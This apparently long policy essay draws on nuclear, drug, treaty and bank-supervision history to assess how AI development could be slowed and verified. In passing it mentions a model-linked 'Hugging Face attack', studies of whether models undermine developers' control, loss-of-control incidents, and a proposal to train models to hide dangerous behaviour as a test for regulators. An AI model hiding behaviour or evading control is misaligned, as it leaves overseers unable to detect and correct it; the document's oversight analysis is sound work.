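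Public opposition to nuclear plants worked partly through the licensing system. Activists learned the engineering and the law so they could challenge the plants credibly, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant cost more than $5 billion but never entered commercial service, because state and local officials refused to support the evacuation plan that the NRC required.

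The most likely explanation is that regulation made plants much more expensive, while weak demand would have stopped many of the orders anyway. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nobody knows whether the rules were worth their cost.

There is a good argument that the rules made nuclear power safer. Early designs took little account of earthquakes or tornadoes, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 exposed another weakness. The meltdown at Three Mile Island happened after relatively few years of reactor operation, though experts had thought such an accident extremely unlikely. The containment building there held in nearly all the radioactive material, and no member of the public is known to have died of radiation from an accident at an American nuclear power plant.

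The opposite argument is that the rules stopped a technology that would have saved lives. Suppose that pollution from coal kills 20 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is within the range of common estimates. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so for each reactor that a utility replaced with coal, pollution killed about 160 people a year. A nuclear regulator is held responsible for a meltdown but not for deaths from coal, so it has little reason to take those deaths into account.

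### The 1962 drug law

In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. The next year, Congress required American drug companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new medicine was safe before selling it. Until 1962, a company could start selling if the FDA didn't reject its application within 60 days, according to another article from the Cato Institute. The agency could extend the deadline to 180 days.

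An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence of its safety. In 1961 doctors in Europe linked the drug, which many women had taken during pregnancy, to severe birth defects. It had harmed thousands of children in West Germany. The US had more than three times as many people, so if Americans had used the drug as widely, it might have harmed 10,000 children or more.

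Congress responded in 1962 by passing reforms that Senator Estes Kefauver had developed to address a different problem, expensive medicines that did little good. He had been holding hearings on them since 1959, and the scandal gave his reforms the support they had lacked. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had a deadline for reviewing applications. The law also responded to thalidomide directly by giving the agency control over tests on people. The manufacturer had supplied the drug to American doctors for experiments that hardly anyone supervised.

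*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) measured how the 1962 US drug law affected the introduction of new medicines. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so Peltzman modeled the earlier ups and downs using the size of the drug market. The model predicted that the number would have recovered to about 41 a year without the law.

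The model uses only 15 years of data, and companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide even without the law. But a comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The US introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have, because the good drugs they lost were worth more than the money they saved on useless ones.

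This estimate leaves out any gains in safety and may undervalue proof that a drug works, which patients and doctors cannot easily judge for themselves. When the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. However, the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The earlier law had already kept the drug off, with the help of a stubborn reviewer.

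Drug companies fought for influence from the start. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* describes how they enlisted academic physicians and the American Medical Association, which also disliked government oversight of treatment. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for target dates for its decisions. Reviews became much faster, but there is some evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, which suggests that reviewers hurried.

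Delay may also discourage companies from developing drugs. Research published by the Mercatus Center found that types of disease whose drug reviews took three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. Difficult diseases may explain part of this link, since they could both lengthen reviews and deter companies.

### What carries over to AI

A national regulator can slow an industry, but the NRC and the FDA did so mostly as a side effect of demanding more safety or better evidence. Neither set out to achieve a particular pace, so their record is little help in judging whether an AI regulator could delay progress by one year without delaying it by five. This may encourage people who want a long pause, but Amodei, who wants only an extra year or two, has more reason to worry. A law could reduce the risk of too long a delay by setting a fixed waiting period or an end date, which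 neither the nuclear rules nor the 1962 law had.

The effect of drug laws has also depended heavily on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 law, a drug was approved automatically unless the agency objected, so a dangerous product would reach the market if the agency was too overworked to act. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for the agency's approval. A similar rule for AI would slow development even if the regulator had too few experts, but it would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

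The 1962 law regulated drug testing because harm could occur before a drug went on sale. The Hugging Face attack is a similar reason to regulate the testing and internal use of AI models. But an AI developer can copy or modify a model much more easily than a company can secretly give an untested drug to thousands of patients. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes from the history of four other technologies that governments can control physical things far more easily than software and knowledge. A regulator's power over AI may therefore depend on controlling chips and data centres.

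Disasters gave regulators many of their powers, but the details often came from existing proposals, most clearly in the case of Kefauver's reforms. If a serious AI accident made Congress act within weeks, it would probably start from one of the bills now before it, even if that bill addressed the wrong danger. This is a good reason to improve the bills while they seem unlikely to pass. Congress can also act before a disaster, as it did with nuclear licensing and the 1926 aviation law, but the government already controlled nuclear technology, and the aviation industry had asked for rules.

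### Could an AI regulator learn fast enough?

The FDA, the FAA and the NRC's predecessor built their expertise over decades, while the products they reviewed changed fairly slowly. The 737 MAX, for example, was a variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that began to study each one only after training would always be behind.

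Money could help with recruitment. In 1992 drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire about 600 more staff over five years. Five hundred AI specialists on $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, the average amount that Anthropic alone will pay Accenture annually to evaluate it. Fees from all the frontier developers could easily cover this, but Congress would have to exempt an AI regulator from normal federal pay limits. The regulator would also need to hire much faster than the FDA did, because some forecasters expect AI to fully automate coding by 2030. It would probably have to start with people from CAISI and outside evaluators such as METR.

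An AI regulator would also need its own people inside the companies. Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA, whereas the NRC pays the resident inspectors it has stationed at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Eash-Gates and colleagues count those inspectors among the causes of slower construction, but some delay is acceptable for a regulator whose purpose is to slow development. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could end up resembling either group, depending on who pays them and whether they can report directly to the government.

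Several signs would show within a year or so whether the regulator was becoming competent:

1. **It finds problems that the companies missed or did not report.** The FAA learned that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful only after the first crash.
2. **Its managers rarely overrule its technical staff**, and they publish their reasons when they do.
3. **It keeps its experts.** If most of them leave for the companies they assess, it will lose both knowledge and independence.
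4. **It sometimes refuses, and it decides on time.** A regulator that approves everything may be too trusting, while one that misses every deadline probably has too few staff.

Congress could find out before an accident whether an AI regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Independent researchers could train several models to hide a dangerous behaviour, mix them with ordinary ones and ask the regulator's staff to identify them. If the staff missed most of the altered models, the regulator's licence would be weak evidence that a model was safe, and a fixed limit on computing power would be safer than relying on the regulator's judgement.

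## What treaties show about restraint between states

Even a highly competent American regulator could not make Chinese developers slow down. That would take an agreement between governments. Governments have signed treaties to limit other things that were profitable or militarily useful, including chemicals that damage the ozone layer, battleships, biological weapons and nuclear missiles.

### The Montreal Protocol

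Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap chemicals, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring far faster than anyone had predicted. Governments agreed in September 1987 to limit CFCs, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the thinning.

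The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990) required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989. They then had to cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer. Each government reported its own production and trade figures every year, and no inspectors visited the factories. Members were to decide at their first meeting how to treat a country that broke the rules.

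Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits on CFCs without negotiating a new treaty. A two-thirds majority could bind all members, provided it represented at least half of their total consumption. In London in June 1990, they replaced the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. A treaty on the pace of AI would need a similar but much faster procedure, since the Protocol requires a review only every four years.

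Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, exports to non-members also counted towards the exporter's own limit, so a country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member had to fit all 100 under its limit instead of 80. Each new member made the outside market smaller, so there was less to gain from free-riding.

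Poorer countries wanted money as well. They pointed out that industrial countries consumed more than 80% of all CFCs, and consumption in poorer countries was growing so quickly that the treaty could fail without them. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the move away from CFCs. It started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Both had joined by the middle of 1992.

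The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that it is one of the few treaties every country has ratified. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest on record, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong polar winds. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the ozone layer to recover by the 2070s.

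The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these would escape into the air, but the leaks are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026).

Scientists can check governments' figures by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

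### What DuPont did before and after governments acted

In the mid-1970s, the American company DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of world capacity. It promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant danger, but it also led the industry's opposition to regulation. DuPont later said it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, which would leave time to wait for the research.

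Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that Johnson Wax and other makers of consumer products began giving up CFC sprays in 1975, before federal agencies proposed to phase out most of the rest. American CFC makers were left with too much capacity, and their prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays, and the American companies lost an estimated 20% of the world market. After that, DuPont had good reason to prefer an international limit to a national one.

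*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent some $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. The company stopped when the threat of regulation faded, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. In 1986 its scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules. That September DuPont announced its support for an international limit. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs and to face less competition, so a treaty could replace a barely profitable product with a more profitable one.

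Accounts differ on how hard DuPont then pushed for a treaty. Smith (1998) writes that from 1986 to 1988 it lobbied for a quick agreement and deeper cuts. *Du Pont*, a critical study by Greenpeace, says the company kept resisting and told Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis requiring the US to act alone. The accounts are easier to reconcile if DuPont wanted a mild treaty to avoid a strict national law. Maxwell and Briscoe support this reading, noting that the company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators wanted ten.

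In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," an environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

The prospect of substitutes mattered a great deal, although the most important ones were years from sale. DuPont's main candidate, HFC-134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Once governments had signed the Protocol, 13 producers pooled their toxicity tests, and DuPont committed more than $75 million to research in two years. By 1989 DuPont planned to start commercial production at the end of 1990, at least two years earlier than people had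 expected in 1988. Falkner argues that such advances then helped governments tighten the treaty.

Higher prices caused little resistance because CFCs were a small part of the price of what customers bought. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began an expensive race to build battleships. Japan's navy took about a third of the country's budget. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, some of them still under construction.

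The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The US and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. With a few exceptions, the five also agreed not to start building ships of these types for ten years.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In return, the US and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions, so Hughes knew how far Japan would give way.

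The treaty had no inspections or fixed penalties. Governments told one another when they started a ship and how big it would be, and a country that cheated risked a new race against American shipyards. This worked well for the number of battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but less well for the size of ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia needed repairs at Gibraltar, where the British found it was well over the treaty's weight limit.

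Competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons, but a country could build as many as it liked, so navies treated the maximum as the standard and raced to build more. Destroyers and submarines had no limit. In 1930 the US, Britain and Japan capped all three types and extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

The treaty also let the US and Japan each convert two unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, which later mattered more than battleships. Japan's two carriers, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A cap on the size of AI training runs might similarly push developers towards methods the cap did not cover, such as letting a trained model reason for longer.

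Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan then secretly built the two largest battleships in history. The halt lasted about 15 years, far longer than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but it did nothing to settle the rivalry in Asia that had made the navies want the ships.

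### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. In 1972 the US, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries signed a convention against developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 without any inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

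The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

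Inspections might have reassured the Soviet side too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme.

Governments spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but in 2001 the US rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheating and could expose military research and companies' trade secrets. American drug companies had raised the same worry about trade secrets, and AI developers could make a similar case against foreign inspectors.

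The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and has nearly 190 members. Most appear to comply, though many never wanted such weapons.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In June 2026, Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as proof that states can verify limits on a complex technology. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

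Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice up to 185 times over 13 years. They also watched the gates of one missile factory in each country around the clock. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray the containers that left it. The American factory, in Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules, which makes it a precedent for foreign inspectors at a company's site.

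A complete ban made inspectors' work easier because a single missile proved a violation. Inspectors checking a limit on the pace of AI development would find permitted training everywhere and would have to judge whether it exceeded the limit.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it later said the tests had begun in the 2000s. Russia denied this and accused the US of violations. The treaty had no court to settle the dispute, and the only serious penalty either side could impose was to withdraw. The US did so on August 2, 2019, and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. It also had another reason to leave, since China had never joined and had built many such missiles. An agreement on AI between the US and China could weaken in the same way if a third country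 caught up.

Anthropic says such systems took decades to build, and that AI does not leave that much time. The INF talks took six years, including a break of more than a year, and inspectors arrived within a month of the treaty taking effect. But both countries already had spy satellites and long experience of arms talks. Six years would also be too long if AI automates its own development by 2030, as some people expect.

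### How the four treaties compare

| | Parties | Ease of checking | Substitutes | What each side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | 24 countries at first, now all | Fairly easy, from trade records and air samples | Nearly ready | Rich countries, a low-profit product and aid money; poor ones, cheap CFCs |
| **Washington Treaty** | Five | Easy to count ships, hard to weigh them | Cruisers, submarines and carriers | The US and Britain, the chance to outbuild Japan; Japan, equality |
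| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Nearly 190 | Very hard | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Weapons that most members did not want |
| **INF Treaty** | Two | Easy with inspectors | Missiles on ships and aircraft | A whole class of missile, with more than twice as many on the Soviet side |

Treaties with fewer parties did not always last longer. The treaty with two members collapsed, while one that every country in the world joined has held.

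Inspections seem to have mattered more. Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while hiding a huge biological weapons programme that nobody could inspect. The comparison is imperfect, because the biological programme was older and Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting the missile treaty. But it at least shows that governments are not simply trustworthy or untrustworthy.

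Substitutes made the treaties easier to sign, but sometimes undermined them. States continued the naval race by building cruisers, whereas the new refrigerants replaced CFCs with much less harm to the ozone layer.

### Weapons that states gave up or never built

Because these treaties are famous, people can easily overlook the weapons that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay on abandoned technologies, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but Vermeer puts the number of states that have ever acquired the weapons at ten. Together, Maas's and Vermeer's counts imply that roughly 70% of the programmes stopped short of a bomb.

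States have also shown restraint without a treaty. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them had failed. Even a mistake about the law can delay a technology. Maas writes that people in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

These cases justify only somewhat more hope than the four treaties alone. Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they seemed useless or too expensive, and few people think that of frontier AI. Many countries that stopped short of building a nuclear weapon had a nuclear-armed ally that protected them and pressed them to stop, but the US and China have no such ally in AI.

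### How AI differs

AI training is harder to detect than anything these treaties limited except biological weapons. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and that its inputs have many other uses. Cheating could also bring a larger advantage. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between the superpowers in 1988, but a developer that kept training while its rivals paused might gain a permanent lead.

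A slowdown would also leave companies without a good substitute to sell, because it would limit capability, and customers want more of it. A strict safety standard, by contrast, could benefit a company that found a safer way to build equally capable models, as the ban on CFCs benefited DuPont.

Private companies would have more influence over an AI treaty than they had over the arms treaties. Governments owned the navies and missiles, but companies own most frontier models, and officials would depend on those companies to learn what was feasible. The Montreal negotiators also depended on companies. Falkner writes that they never seriously considered having governments develop the substitutes. He also shows how companies' products shaped national policies. The British company ICI had invested more heavily than DuPont in substitutes without chlorine, and most European governments later pressed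 for an early end to the chlorine-based ones that DuPont still sold. American and Chinese negotiators might likewise favour whichever limits hurt their own developers least.

The chip supply is the closest parallel to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks a pause would be impossible to enforce without control over the supply of chips, whose manufacture is concentrated in the Taiwanese company TSMC. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that stayed outside, much as members of the Protocol refused to trade CFCs with countries outside it. This threat would put the most pressure on China now, while American companies still have better access to computing power. Goldstein expects China to try to close that gap, and a country that can make enough of its own advanced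 chips has much less to lose by refusing to sign.

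## Who could check that everyone has slowed down?

The threat of losing access to chips may bring a country into an agreement, but someone still has to check whether it complies. Checking is necessary whoever coordinates the slowdown. Companies will hold back only if they can tell that the others have too, and a regulator can punish only the breaches it knows about. Even if everything were left to liability, someone would have to establish what a company did before a court could make it pay damages.

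The checking doesn't have to be perfect. In the illustrative stag hunt, slowing down was a developer's best choice only if it was at least 84% confident that its rival would slow down too. Suppose the developer starts at 50%, and an inspector who never raises false alarms then reports no breach. If the inspector would catch half of all breaches, the developer's confidence rises only to 67%. It reaches 84% if the inspector would catch about 81% of them.

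### What a checker would have to see

A slowdown could limit any of five things, and most of them are visible only from inside a company.

| | What outsiders can learn | What someone inside can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Total computing power** | A rough figure, from chip sales, construction and electricity use | An exact figure, from company records |
| **Division between customers and research** | Very little | The shares, from records of what the chips are doing |
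| **Training runs** | Very little until a model comes out | When each run starts and how large it is |
| **Use of AI in research** | What the company chooses to publish | Spending on AI agents, and a rough estimate of their effect |
| **Unreleased models** | Very little | How capable they are, by testing them |

The inside information exists. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that when METR studied Anthropic's pace in the autumn, it saw figures on training compute, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models. The use of AI in research is the hardest thing to check, because someone has to judge which work counts as research and how much the AI contributed. A limit on quantities, such as the shares of computing power that the AI Futures Project proposed, requires less judgement.

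Testing finished models cannot replace having evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

### Bank supervisors as a model

Under Amodei's September pledge, embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

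American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners work for the government, the law lets them see the bank's records and question its officers, and the bank cannot send them away. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. They keep most of their findings secret, but they don't have to rely on public pressure because their agency can order a bank to change.

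In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after the bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted more than seven years. It is a closer precedent for limiting the pace of AI development than most safety rules are, although a regulator can measure a bank's assets far more easily than an AI company's progress.

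Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

AI evaluators have no such agency behind them. If a company ignores their advice, they can do little except tell the public, so restrictions on what they may publish matter more than they would for a bank examiner. There are also very few of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

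### Who has been inside since September

The six people are from METR, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that they had begun work with employee-like access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

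Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This is close to what Amodei promised. The ban on architecture would hardly matter to someone counting training runs, but would make it harder to judge how fast the company was improving its algorithms.

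Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement is further from its promise. In September Altman had also offered employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, instead announced projects with four organisations:

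- **Apollo Research** has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
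- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Those researchers are also the main audience for its findings.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to staff. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking such commitments would be an evaluator's main job in a slowdown.

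The limits on publishing are just as important. Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might never learn of a finding about a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also lets assessors ask to speak to more staff. But it had recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the attack. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Even if OpenAI was right to fire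 them, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

### Who pays, appoints and dismisses the evaluators

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before its August funding update, so it could survive losing one company's goodwill. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either.

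Evaluators can depend on the companies even when they aren't paid by them. The companies choose their evaluators and can usually end the arrangement, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed that any of the four companies METR reviewed could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. An evaluator that wants to return next year therefore has some reason to be tactful.

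Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full report. The public will get a redacted version. If an assessor working on these terms found that OpenAI had broken an agreement to slow down, OpenAI's directors would see all the evidence, but its rivals might not.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

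The best test of private auditing so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The assessment began before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

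By one estimate, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have recently grown about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Access to private information let METR check one of Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, which METR could read, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR had already criticised Anthropic in a May 2026 review, which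 concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A private auditor can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

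Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a dilemma for a slowdown, since evidence that reassures a rival could also help it accelerate. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone outside the industry read it without giving it to competitors.

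Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can examine it and judge for themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly.

Her argument is strongest for a limit on risk. A rule that no company may start a large training run before March is much more precise, and an auditor could report compliance without describing the run. Redactions would do less damage to such a report, if rivals trusted the auditor.

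METR's wide uncertainty is another reason to prefer precise rules. If Anthropic halved its pace and METR measured the next year's progress with the same proportional uncertainty, the estimate would be about 0.95, with a range of roughly 0.75 to 1.4. That is just below the earlier range of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic cut its pace by only a quarter, the range would be about 1.1 to 2.1, which overlaps the earlier one. Benchmark scores might confirm a drastic slowdown after a year, but a checker would have to count computing power or training runs to detect a mild one within months.

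### Four possible checkers

| | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival companies** | Shallow, because each guards its secrets | Low, since each competes with the company it checks | Only what a contract provides | Companies that sign |
| **Private auditor** | Deep if the company agrees | Depends on who pays and appoints it | None of its own | Companies that admit it |
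| **National agency** | As deep as the law allows | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Orders, fines and demands for documents | Companies within its jurisdiction |
| **International body** | Whatever member states allow | Not under any one government | Little; it reports breaches to governments | Member states |

Rival companies know best what to look for, but if they inspected each other, they would see one another's research and create evidence for an antitrust case. A private auditor would avoid most of these problems and could start at once. But an auditor working inside every frontier developer would hold secrets from all of them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

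Private auditors also struggle with the volume of material. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A national agency would have the same difficulty, but it could demand more time.

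Only a state can force a company to reveal what it would rather hide. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state's lawyers can seek internal documents through the court, regardless of what OpenAI has agreed with its assessors.

A government could leave some of the checking to private groups. If Congress required embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, METR or another private group could do the work, and the law would guarantee its access. The evaluators would be even more independent if the agency chose them and paid them from a fee on all developers.

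An international body could find a breach but would rely on governments to respond. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the agency referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

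### Checking computing power across borders

American auditors cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without China's permission. The two governments would have to agree on a way to count each other's AI chips and verify what they were being used for, without exposing the models that ran on them.

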